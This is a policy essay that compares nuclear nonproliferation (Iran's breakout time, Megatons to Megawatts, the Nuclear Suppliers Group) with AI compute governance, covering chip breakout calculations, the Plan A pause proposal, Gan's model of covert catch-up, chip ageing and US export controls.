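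The IAEA says in its June report on Iran, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), that it cannot give the size, composition or whereabouts of the enriched uranium. The agency aims to check the highly enriched uranium monthly, but by mid-November its last check was 17 months old. American and Iranian officials have both said that Iran has not resumed enrichment. Iran's foreign minister said in March that the uranium lay under rubble and that Iran had no plan to recover it. But satellite images showed regular traffic before the war at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored some of its 60% uranium.

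Nobody outside Iran can now calculate a reliable breakout time, because outsiders don't know the size of the uranium stock or the number of working centrifuges. Iran Watch's estimates for five bombs, written after the 2025 strikes, range from less than a month to several years, depending on what Iran can recover. CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* also describes differences between American and Israeli intelligence assessments.

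### Working weapons and secret plants

Breakout time covers only the fissile material. Iran would still have had to turn the uranium gas into metal, shape it, surround it with precisely timed explosives and fit the device to a missile or aircraft. The chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff said in 2023 that this would take several months, and a State Department official had put it at about a year. The Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes* gives months for a crude device and a year or more for a missile warhead.

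A short breakout time is also weak evidence of an intention to build a bomb. For more than a year before the strikes, Iran had been able to make enough material for a bomb within days, but the Arms Control Association points out that neither the IAEA nor the American and Israeli governments had presented evidence that it had decided to build one. Jeffrey Lewis, a specialist in nuclear proliferation, told Scientific American much the same after the 2026 war began. Breakout time is still useful in practice because weapons can be assembled in small laboratories that are hard to find, so producing the material is the last stage that inspectors can watch with much confidence.

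The more damaging criticism is that the one-year figure assumed Iran would use its declared facilities, although the US government had judged that it was more likely to use hidden ones. Neither the US government nor the IAEA has publicly described evidence of a secret enrichment programme. But inspectors lost the ability to monitor Iran's centrifuge factories in February 2021. Iran Watch calculates that if the number of advanced centrifuges Iran made after that exceeded the number it installed by just 10%, it would have over 1,300 spares. In the Arms Control Association's worst case, Iran had already moved such centrifuges and some uranium enriched to 60% to a small hidden site, and its breakout time would be weeks.

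A breakout time is useful only alongside an estimate of how quickly someone would notice the attempt. Before the strikes, Iran's breakout time was close to zero, but inspectors visited its enrichment plants often and would probably have seen a move to weapons grade. After the strikes, Iran may have needed much longer, but inspectors had no access to the plants.

### A breakout time for chips

The same calculation works for AI chips, with computing operations in place of separative work:

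time = FLOP of the forbidden training run ÷ FLOP per second available

The FLOP per second a stock of chips can deliver is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each chip and by the share of that speed achieved in practice. For 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their top speed, this is 10<sup>5</sup> × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4, or 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per second. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take 2.5 million seconds, about 29 days. A million H100s would need about three days, if the operator could link them well enough to keep the same efficiency.

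By the same formula, a counterpart to the 2015 deal that guaranteed a year's warning of a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run would have to limit each operator to about 7,900 H100s. That is a small fraction of the chips at Amazon's Indiana site. Better algorithms would lower this limit every year, much as experience with advanced centrifuges shortened Iran's breakout time, and a treaty cannot easily reverse either kind of progress.

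The criticisms of breakout time also apply to estimates for chips. A developer needs data, software and staff who have trained large models before, much as a bomb-maker needs more than uranium. A government with 100,000 chips and no such staff would take far longer than a month. Hidden chips would make the real time shorter than the calculated one.

### Existing models and commercial chips

Few developers would have to start from nothing. They could take an existing model, which can already handle language, programming and a great deal of science, and train it further to add a particular skill. A cheat would have to do only that further training, just as a state with uranium enriched to 5% has to do only the last third of the enrichment work. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 started from an existing model. Suppose the extra training takes a tenth or a hundredth of the compute of a 10<sup>26</sup>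 FLOP run.

| Training still needed | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s | 1,000,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, from nothing | 289 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a tenth | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a hundredth | 3 days | 7 hours | 42 minutes |

No one can say which row applies in general. Physics fixes the share of enrichment work left once uranium is enriched to 5%, but the training left depends on the starting model and on the ability someone wants to add. If the model already has the dangerous ability and only refuses to use it, the remaining training might be very small. Any number of developers can also start from copies of the same weights, whereas partly enriched uranium is used up when it is enriched further.

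A company with reactor fuel enriched to 3–5% cannot make a bomb from it without an enrichment plant, but a cloud company can move its chips from customers' work to a forbidden training run by changing the software. Google could not join all its chips into one efficient cluster, but a tenth of them, equal to about 500,000 H100s, would complete 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about six days.

For the largest companies, a breakout time of a few days is normal, so it would not distinguish a suspicious operator from an innocent one, although a one-week breakout time did in Iran's case. Fast detection therefore matters more for chips than for uranium. A monthly visit would come too late, but the detectors that Kimpson and colleagues tested on a building's simulated power use combined their readings over a day.

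### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, which publishes detailed scenarios of AI development, has proposed an agreement that would depend on such monitoring for years. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 and subtitled "Plan A", presents the recommendation as a story in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They agree in 2029 not to race, pause frontier development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each side declares its computing power, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Training takes place only in audited clusters, and both countries make their research transparent.

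Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post that supports the plan, reports that the planners expect to find 98.5% of existing chips through customer records and the size of the data centres. Governments would then move the chips to licensed sites, which the other side could inspect using monitoring technology that is one or two years from being ready. In their summary of a podcast on the plan, Rodriguez and Cox say that the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre. AI accelerationists have criticised the proposal, and Semafor reports that they reject the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity.

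Epoch AI's estimates imply that the world had computing power equal to about 20 million H100s at the end of 2025. The missing 1.5% would be 300,000 H100s. By the breakout formula, that is enough for a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run in ten days if one government held them all. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the planners argue that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. That is reasonable while the open projects are advancing, but during a pause a covert project only has to catch up with them. *Additional research for Plan A* describes different intuitions within the Plan A team and "substantial uncertainty" about how covert projects would go.

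### Gan's shrinking window

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, worked out how long catching up would take. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, imagines a leading country and a follower six months behind that both agree to pause. The follower then continues in secret. It advances through its own research and by copying the leader's ideas, and copying at first supplies 81% of its progress. As it gets closer there is less left to copy. In a simplified version with constant speeds, the catch-up time is:

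T = ln(1 + u) / δ

Here δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month, and u is the ratio of copying to the follower's own research when the pause begins. If u is 3.9 and δ is about 13%, T is 12 months, twice the original lead. The full model, in which research speeds up as AI improves, starts from the same 12 months.

Gan also assumes that both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so that their compute doubles every six months. The gap between the two countries' models stays the same, but a follower that starts cheating later has more chips to close it with. Catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after a year and 5.74 after two.

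This matters because a government deciding whether to cheat has to weigh the chance of being discovered. Gan gives each government a value of 2.5 if both keep to the pause, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1.0 if discovery leads to an open race. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of discovery in time reaches 32%, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. If monitoring produces discoveries at an average rate of *m* a month, the chance of at least one within *w* months is 1 − e<sup>−*mw*</sup>, so *m* has to rise as *w* shrinks to keep that chance at 32%.

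| Month when cheating starts | Catch-up time (months) | Discoveries a month needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 |

Monitoring costs money, and in this example neither country would pay for a rate above 0.056. The agreement therefore stops being worthwhile at month 18.9, when catch-up time falls below 6.89 months. Even before then, a government might want more than deterrence, because a follower that cheated at the threshold would still succeed about two times in three.

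The date when cooperation ends depends heavily on the assumptions. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, while doubling it means the agreement never starts. Cooperation ends in month 10.9 if either the leader needs two months to restart after an alarm or compute doubles every three months. If both countries commit to the same safety research, which would make cooperation safer, it lasts until month 25.5. If the follower has as much compute as the leader and relies on its own research, it catches up in 4.4 months, and the agreement fails from the start at the baseline cost of monitoring.

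Gan chose the values of each outcome for illustration and took the six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgements, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. The model also treats a temporary lead as valuable in itself. If the follower cheats throughout a three-year pause, it overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts with faster research and still reaches the most advanced level first. The monitoring cost does not include the secrets a country might lose by letting inspectors in. The finding that the window shrinks is more reliable than the date, because it held in every variant that began with a window.

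Gan's example differs from Plan A in several ways. Its pause lasts three years instead of five and begins at an earlier stage, when AI can automate machine-learning engineering rather than match top human experts. Some differences probably count against Plan A. Six years of transparent research before the pause would tend to narrow the gap between the two countries, and Gan finds that closely matched countries have less time to respond. Other differences might help Plan A, such as monitoring that is cheaper than Gan assumed.

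*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* compares chips that pile up during a pause to "dry tinder" that could make progress faster and more dangerous after the pause ends. In an earlier paper, Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a lab that pauses can catch up afterwards because it resumes with more compute. In that paper, a pause reduces risk if it starts before month 12.8 of an 18-month period of rapid progress, and raises risk if it starts later.

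If compute stopped growing in Gan's model, a follower that cheated in the second year would have no more chips than one that cheated in the first. The 2015 deal did something similar by limiting Iran's enrichment capacity as well as its uranium. Stopping the growth of compute, however, would mean halting sales of nearly 16 million chips a year, most of them to companies that had broken no rule.

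## Russia's surplus weapons uranium and the ageing of AI chips

Halting production of weapons uranium does not reduce the existing stock. Governments that stopped decades ago still hold hundreds of tonnes, and none of it has become less useful. AI chips, however, wear out, and newer, faster chips outnumber them long before that. The value of cutting off a country's chip supply depends largely on how quickly its existing chips age.

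### Material that outlasts governments

Plutonium-239, the main isotope in weapons plutonium, has a half-life of about 24,000 years, and uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years. Over half a century, 8 kg of plutonium-239 would lose about 12 grams to decay, and 500 tonnes of uranium-235 would lose about 25 grams. Modern warheads also contain tritium, a form of hydrogen that boosts the explosion. Tritium has a half-life of about 12 years, so the warheads' owners have to keep replacing it, but a simple fission bomb needs none.

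The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts, estimates the world's stocks of fissile material each year. The figures below come from IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) and are for the start of 2025.

| Material | In weapons or available for them (tonnes) | Not available for weapons (tonnes) | Total (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly enriched uranium, unirradiated | 1,100 | 140 | 1,240 |
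| Separated plutonium | 140 | 430 | 570 |

The plutonium alone amounts to about 71,000 significant quantities of 8 kg each. Material is often classed as "not available" only because a government has promised not to use it in weapons. Of those 430 tonnes of plutonium, 165 are under international safeguards or monitoring. France has said it will use plutonium and uranium from its dismantled weapons to make new ones if necessary. Only a few countries, such as India and Pakistan, still produce fissile material for military use, so a worldwide ban on production would barely change the total.

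### Megatons to Megawatts

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Russia was left with far more weapons uranium than it needed. That year, Thomas Neff, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested that Russia dilute some of it and sell it as fuel for power stations. According to Good Energy Collective, an American policy group, the plan had to address worries that the sales would push down uranium prices and hurt American producers. The two governments signed an agreement in 1993, and commercial companies on each side handled the annual sales. The last shipment reached Baltimore in December 2013. The White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Caitlin Hayden* (2013) said that Russia had by then diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from 20,000 warheads. The fuel had supplied about 10% of American electricity.

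Dilution reverses enrichment. Operators turned the weapons uranium into gas and mixed it with uranium containing much less uranium-235. If *h* is the enrichment of the weapons uranium, *b* that of the diluting uranium and *p* that of the product, each kilogram of weapons uranium needs this many kilograms of the diluting uranium:

(h − p) / (p − b)

Diluting 1 kg of weapons uranium from 90% to 4.4% enrichment takes about 29.5 kg of uranium enriched to 1.5%. At that ratio, the 500 tonnes of weapons uranium would have become about 15,000 tonnes of reactor fuel.

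Russia could have cheated by enriching natural uranium to reactor grade, selling that, and keeping its weapons uranium. To rule this out, American monitors made 24 visits a year to four Russian plants, as Oak Ridge Today's *Deliveries are 95 percent complete* reports, and up to four monitors could work year-round at the plant in Novouralsk. Their portable detectors measured the uranium's radiation to determine its enrichment. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2024), which supplied the detectors, reports 2,500 to 3,000 measurements a year.

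From 1999, instruments also monitored the mixing continuously. They measured flow and enrichment in the pipes carrying the weapons uranium, the diluting uranium and the product. The uranium-235 entering through the first two pipes had to match the amount leaving through the third. If an operator had put less enriched uranium through the first pipe, its enrichment reading would have been too low. Russian monitors visited five American fuel factories to confirm that the fuel was going only to power reactors.

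These checks covered only the uranium that Russia had agreed to sell, so the Americans learned little from them about how much it was keeping. Russia also had good reason to comply, since it earned money from each delivery. The dilution could be reversed until American reactors burned the fuel, because a country with centrifuges could enrich the diluted uranium again, and most of the enrichment work would already be done.

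### The plutonium agreement

The two governments tried to do the same with plutonium. In an agreement signed in 2000 and amended in 2010, each promised to dispose of 34 tonnes. The Moscow Times (2025) cites an American estimate that the combined 68 tonnes was enough for about 17,000 weapons, which matches the US Department of Energy's figure of 4 kg per weapon.

Plutonium is harder to dispose of than highly enriched uranium, which plants can mix with uranium-238 and sell as ordinary fuel. Chemists can separate plutonium from uranium after the two are mixed, and fuel made from the mixture costs more than ordinary fuel. Plutonium disposal therefore depended on governments being willing to pay for it for decades.

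The United States began building a fuel plant, found it too expensive and decided to dilute its plutonium with other material and bury it. Russia objected that the plutonium would still be weapons-grade if someone dug it up. President Putin suspended the agreement in October 2016, citing American "unfriendly actions" and Washington's "inability" to meet its obligations (Reif, *Russia Suspends Plutonium Agreement*). In May 2025 the United States ended the burial programme too and offered the plutonium to industry. Russia formally withdrew from the agreement that October (IPFM, *Russia withdraws from the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement*, 2025). Its pledge not to use the material in weapons remains in force, but the plutonium still exists and a later government could abandon the pledge.

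### How long a chip lasts

A stock of AI chips shrinks without any agreement because chips fail, although the rate is uncertain. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, says in *How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?* (2025) that about 9% of graphics processors (GPUs) fail each year, compared with about 5% of ordinary processors. At a constant 9% a year and without repairs, half the chips would have failed after a little over seven years. The same article gives an estimate of five to ten years for a chip's physical life.

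Large clusters have frequent failures even when each chip is reliable. *GPU Useful Life*, an anonymous compilation of evidence, describes a Meta study that followed 24,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips for 11 months. Individual chips rarely failed, but something in the cluster broke every day. At Bader's 9% annual failure rate, a cluster of that size would lose about six chips a day. The compilation also cites a claim that 15% of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips had to go back to the manufacturer, but those were early defects that testing can catch, so they are weak evidence about ageing.

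Other evidence suggests that AI chips last longer. According to Goedecke, a software engineer who reviewed the question, the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server, a model that dates from 2020. Google has reported running its own eight-year-old chips at full use, and in *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025), Nvidia's finance chief says six-year-old GPUs are also fully used. All three companies benefit if customers and investors believe that chips last. Epoch AI assumes a typical life of three to six years. Large AI data centres are too new for anyone to have good records of how chips behave after that.

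### The dispute over depreciation

Accountants still have to estimate how long a chip will last. A company that buys a $30,000 chip spreads the cost over the chip's expected life, recording an expense of $10,000 a year if it expects three years and $5,000 if it expects six. Assuming a longer life makes current profits look higher. A 2025 comparison by theCUBE Research shows Google, Microsoft and the specialised cloud company CoreWeave using six years, Lambda five and Nebius four.

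Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the 2008 housing collapse, called this stretching of lifetimes a common form of fraud. Fortune (2025) reports his estimate that large technology companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. It also reports a reply from the research firm Alpine Macro that such fears are overstated.

Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) suggested testing whether older chips keep their value by looking at whether people pay well to rent them. In December 2025 they apparently did not, but in spring 2026 SemiAnalysis reported in *The Great GPU Shortage* that H100 rents had risen 40%. By 7 September an H100 cost $3.28 an hour to rent, up from $2.69 a month earlier, according to 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. In November 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026) put the rise over a year at nearly 60%, although some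 analysts thought it reflected tighter credit.

The September prices suggest a shortage. A newer B200 rented for $6.75 an hour, about twice as much as an H100, but does about two and a half times as many 8-bit operations a second. Customers were paying roughly a fifth more per operation for the older chip, presumably because they could not get enough new ones. The prices don't show how long chips last, and they could fall quickly once supply catches up. But the extreme case raised by Princeton CITP, in which an old chip earns less than its electricity costs, is a long way off. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and a data centre uses about twice as much power as its chips, so at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour the electricity for an H100 costs about 14 cents an hour.

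### Worn out or outclassed

Most chips leave the most demanding work before they break. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the publication of the last leading model trained on it, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years across designs. Newer chips do more computing per dollar and per watt, so a company with a limited power supply may replace a working chip to get more computing from the same electricity.

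Developers move outclassed chips to answering users' questions or training smaller models, and researchers go on using them. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts 15,327 papers that mention the older A100, against 9,823 for the H100 and H200. A chip that a company writes off after five or six years therefore remains a security concern, since someone else can buy it.

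Its share of the world's computing power falls all the same. Chips that are now more than three years old made up the entire stock three years ago. If installed compute doubles every T months, they can be at most this share of today's total:

2<sup>−36/T</sup>

Failures since then reduce the share. The result is sensitive to T, and Epoch AI's growth estimates vary with the period and chips they cover.

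| Estimate | Growth a year | T (months) | Largest possible share older than three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips, 2019–2024 | 2.3 times | 10 | 8% |
| All main designers, since 2022 | 3.3 times | 7 | 3% |
| Latest year, published November 2026 | 2.6 times | 8.7 | 6% |

The last row, from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, probably overstates the share of old chips today, because growth in 2024 and 2025 was faster than 2.6 times a year. The share can be estimated directly from Epoch AI's sales figures, which add up to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents for 2022 and 2023. If the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and the total grew 2.6 times in 2026, the chips sold in 2022 and 2023 would be about 3% of the stock by the end of 2026, even if they all still worked.

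### What a cut-off of chips would do

If a country with 10% of the world's compute could get no more chips while everyone else's stock grew 2.6-fold each year, its share would fall to about 4% after one year, 1.6% after two and 0.6% after three. This would happen even if none of its chips failed, so the dispute over chip lifetimes hardly matters here. A country that stopped getting uranium in 1990 would still have as much today, and its bombs would be no weaker because rivals had bought more.

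The older chips' share would fall faster for some kinds of work. Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6 times in the latest year, because newer chips have better memory and connections as well as more raw speed. After three years at that rate, the older chips would provide about 1% of the total. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a country with a fixed stock would also soon be unable to compete in training the best models.

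A real cut-off would be less complete. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI's Venkat Somala expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. These forecasts suggest that Chinese factories would slow China's relative decline only slightly in the next few years, but they could be wrong, and a cut-off would give China a stronger reason to invest in chipmaking.

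### A fixed danger gets cheaper

Relative decline does not help much if the worry is a particular AI ability, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute that ability requires. On the trend that Scher and colleagues cite, the requirement falls to a third of its previous level each year. The table follows a stock of 10,000 H100s that loses 9% of its chips a year and gets no replacements. The training run initially needs 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and the chips work at 40% of full speed.

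| Years after cut-off | Chips still working | Share of world compute, compared with the start | Time to reach the same ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 100% | 289 days |
| 1 | 9,100 | 35% | 106 days |
| 2 | 8,280 | 12% | 39 days |
| 3 | 7,540 | 4% | 14 days |

After three years, the owner has lost a quarter of the chips, and the rest have lost almost all of their relative importance, but the owner can train the same model about twenty times faster. A limit on chips that initially gave other governments most of a year's warning would by then give them two weeks.

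The owner may not need to train a model. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that the best of these models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026. In cyber capabilities, the gap was six to seven months in October. Running a downloaded model still takes chips, but Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Part of that decline comes from cheaper chips, which a cut-off country would not get. Ornn argues in *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* that demand for open models is one reason older GPUs stay useful, though Ornn sells data on chip prices and has an interest in an active rental market.

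The evidence for this second effect is weaker than the evidence for relative decline. Sales figures show directly that the stock is growing, whereas the threefold annual saving is an average over past methods and may not continue. Some new methods also rely on number formats or amounts of memory that old chips lack. Falling compute requirements matter less for abilities whose effect depends on an opponent. An old model that finds software flaws is less dangerous if defenders have already used a better one to fix them.

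### Buying back old chips

The closest counterpart to Megatons to Megawatts would be a programme to buy old chips and destroy them. This would be easier to verify than dilution, since an inspector can watch a machine crush a numbered chip, and nobody can turn the fragments back into a processor. Paying for the programme would be harder because a crushed chip has almost no value, whereas power companies wanted the diluted Russian uranium, so their customers covered much of the cost. A working H100 rented around the clock at September's price would bring in about $29,000 a year, more than Nvidia's average price of about $25,000 for the chip. Buying 1.6 million H100-equivalents at $25,000 each would cost about $40 billion and remove about 3% of the world's compute.

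## The Nuclear Suppliers Group and coordinated export controls on chips

A country that can't get new AI chips falls behind quickly, but cutting it off works only if every important supplier takes part. Nuclear exporters faced the same problem in the 1970s and formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose 48 member governments apply common rules to exports of nuclear material and equipment. Chip exporters have no similar group, so the United States writes most of the rules and presses other countries to match them.

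### India's 1974 test

In 1956 Canada agreed to help India build a research reactor at Trombay, near Bombay. The United States supplied the heavy water to slow its neutrons. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but the IAEA did not exist yet and the agreement gave nobody a right to inspect. Indian engineers built their own reprocessing plant, separated plutonium from the reactor's spent fuel and, on 18 May 1974, exploded a device beneath the Rajasthan desert. The government called it a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and said it had kept its promise. India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the test did not violate it.

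Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids members to supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to produce it, to any country the treaty does not recognise as a nuclear-weapon state, unless the IAEA safeguards the material involved. A committee of treaty members had been working since 1971 on a list of the equipment this covered, but France, one of the main exporters, had stayed outside the treaty. In 1975 seven exporters (Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany) began meeting privately in London. The Soviet Union and the United States could cooperate on this during the Cold War because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. The group published its guidelines in 1978.

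After issuing its 1978 guidelines, the Nuclear Suppliers Group stopped meeting for more than a decade. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had been building a secret enrichment programme, partly with ordinary industrial equipment bought from companies in the exporting countries. The guidelines did not cover most of that equipment. The group started meeting again and in 1992 adopted two rules that are now central to its controls, a list of dual-use goods and a requirement for full safeguards.

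### How the group works

The trigger list covers goods made for nuclear use, such as reactors, fuel, reprocessing equipment and centrifuge parts. Exporting any of them triggers a requirement for safeguards. The buyer's government must also promise not to use the goods in an explosive, to guard them against theft and to ask permission before passing on the most sensitive ones.

Since 1992 the group has required buyers other than the five recognised nuclear powers to accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in their countries, not just on the imported goods. Under the older rule, a government could import a safeguarded reactor and use the staff and experience it gained to run a secret or uninspected weapons programme alongside the reactor.

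The dual-use list covers goods with many ordinary customers, such as precision machine tools, high-strength steel, carbon fibre, vacuum pumps and frequency converters. A supplier can sell a machine tool to a car factory without demanding full safeguards, but it must refuse the sale if it sees an unacceptable risk that the tool will end up in a bomb programme or an uninspected enrichment or reprocessing plant.

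Notices of refusal keep suppliers from undercutting one another. If German officials turn down an order for vacuum pumps, they tell the other members. If the buyer then goes to a Japanese company for essentially the same pumps, Japanese officials should consult Germany before approving the sale. They can still approve it, but they know what worried the Germans, and the German company has some assurance that a competitor will not simply pick up the sale. Without that assurance, companies would press their governments to stop refusing exports.

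The Nuclear Suppliers Group decides by consensus, so any member can block a new rule or a new member. Each government puts the group's guidelines, which are not a treaty, into its own law and makes its own licensing decisions. The group has no formal penalty for a member that ignores the guidelines.

### India's exemption and Pakistan's reactors

The export rules slowed India's civilian programme without stopping it. Canada ended its cooperation, and Indian engineers finished a power reactor the Canadians had left incomplete and built more of a similar design. But India could not easily replace foreign uranium, and by 2008 its reactors were running at about half their capacity, largely because it mined too little of its own.

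By then the United States wanted India as a partner and a customer. In September 2008, after heavy American lobbying, the group's 45 members exempted India from full safeguards, their main condition for exports, even though an Indian nuclear test had led to the group's creation. Several smaller members, including Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, had held out until almost the end. India promised to keep its moratorium on nuclear tests and to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards, leaving the other eight free of inspection. Supporters rightly noted that this would open more of India's reactors to inspectors, and critics rightly replied that importing uranium for the civilian reactors would free India's own uranium for weapons.

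When China joined the group in 2004, it said that an earlier contract allowed it to finish a second power reactor at Chashma in Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons and does not accept full safeguards. It later built two more reactors at Chashma and two much larger ones near Karachi, and said that the old agreements covered these too. The United States and other members disagreed, but the group could not rule against China without China's consent. The IAEA safeguards the reactors themselves, so the sales met the treaty's export rule but, as most members read it, broke the group's stricter one. China has also blocked India's application to join since 2016.

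Because the Nuclear Suppliers Group decides by consensus, most governments regard its rules as fair, but the rules constrain its most powerful members least. Smaller suppliers have mostly followed them.

### Allies join the American rules

On 7 October 2022 BIS restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of the equipment needed to make advanced chips. It also barred Americans from helping advanced chip factories there. Because the United States acted alone, companies in Japan and the Netherlands could still sell equipment that their American competitors could not, which is the problem that notices of refusal were meant to solve.

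In January 2023 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an unpublished understanding. Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its licensing list that July. In September the Netherlands began requiring export licences for some of the machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon. The Dutch company ASML makes these machines and is the only maker of the most advanced kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet light. The Dutch government had never let ASML ship that kind to China. Neither the Japanese nor the Dutch rules named China.

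The three countries had no joint list and no agreed test for when to refuse a licence. They could have used the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods. But it also works by consensus, so Russia, as a member, could have blocked decisions.

Jenkins, drawing on experience as the State Department's under secretary for arms control, argues in *Selling Our Way to National Insecurity* (2026) that export controls work best when other relevant countries restrict similar goods, and that it is worth persuading them to do so. Jenkins adds that other governments will judge from Washington's conduct whether it puts money or security first. BIS gave them some reason to question Washington's priorities when it changed its policy on selling chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, as Baker McKenzie's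 *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) reports.

### American law and foreign-made chips

When persuasion is not enough, the United States relies on its foreign direct product rules. These apply American export law to goods made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses some of these, so a chip that a Taiwanese company makes in Taiwan for a customer elsewhere in Asia can need an American licence.

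Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes one use of this power. In October 2023 BIS blacklisted two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all. Any foundry, anywhere in the world, then needed a BIS licence to send these companies the chips it made for them. The Suppliers Group has never had a comparable power. Each member government controls exports from its own territory and consults the others about theirs.

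American rules also depend on where the buyer is headquartered. In November 2023, BIS first required licences for advanced chips going to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo, even if the chips were shipped elsewhere. On 31 May 2026 it confirmed that the requirement still covered those companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The confirmation was needed because it was unclear which rules still applied after a much more ambitious one failed.

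### The AI Diffusion Rule

In the last days of the Biden administration, in January 2025, the United States issued the AI Diffusion Rule, the closest it has come to rationing compute worldwide. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy chips almost freely, and countries under an arms embargo could buy almost none. Most countries fell in between and were each limited to 790 million TPP through 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s, though approved data-centre companies could install more. The rule also placed export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models.

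This limit on quantity would have filled the gap that a limit on quality leaves, but like Hafstad's cap on reactor fuel in the 1950s, it did not last. BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, two days before the compliance date given by GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress. Morrison Foerster describes protests from the industry and from American partners and allies, many of whom the rule had placed in the middle tier.

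The announcement did not repeal the rule. Miller Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026), a law firm's mid-year review, found that it was still in the federal code but that BIS was declining to enforce it. A later rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, removed most of it, including the control on model weights, 22 months after the original was published. BIS kept one important part, the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

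The November rule also makes it harder for foundries to rely on customers' claims about their chips. A foundry must presume that an advanced processor is a controlled data-centre chip unless it can show otherwise, and the rule narrows the ways of showing this when the chip's designer is not on an approved list. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it.

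One agency can therefore write a global system, suspend it and replace it within two years, and other governments have no formal say. In the Suppliers Group, every member has to agree to an exemption, so the one for India took three years of diplomacy. Consensus makes rules slow to tighten but also hard to abandon, which matters to a government deciding whether to give up sales for a common policy.

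### Pax Silica and the MATCH Act

At the start of December 2026, the United States had two initiatives under way to bring its allies into line, one by invitation and the other by threat.

Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, is a group of countries that cooperate on the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to data centres. On 15 November 2026 ten of them signed a declaration in San Francisco. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) lists the signatories as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. The signatories plan five working groups, including one on technology security, and promise to act on unauthorised technology transfers, but have not decided how to do any of this. According to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement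 on AI security* (2026), the declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions.

Judging by its signatories, this is far from a suppliers' group. Taiwan, the home of TSMC, is missing. The Netherlands is also missing, although *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance* (Martindale, 2026) reported that it had joined Pax Silica in June. Several signatories matter mainly as chip buyers or data centre locations. India, which is still outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group, is a founding signatory.

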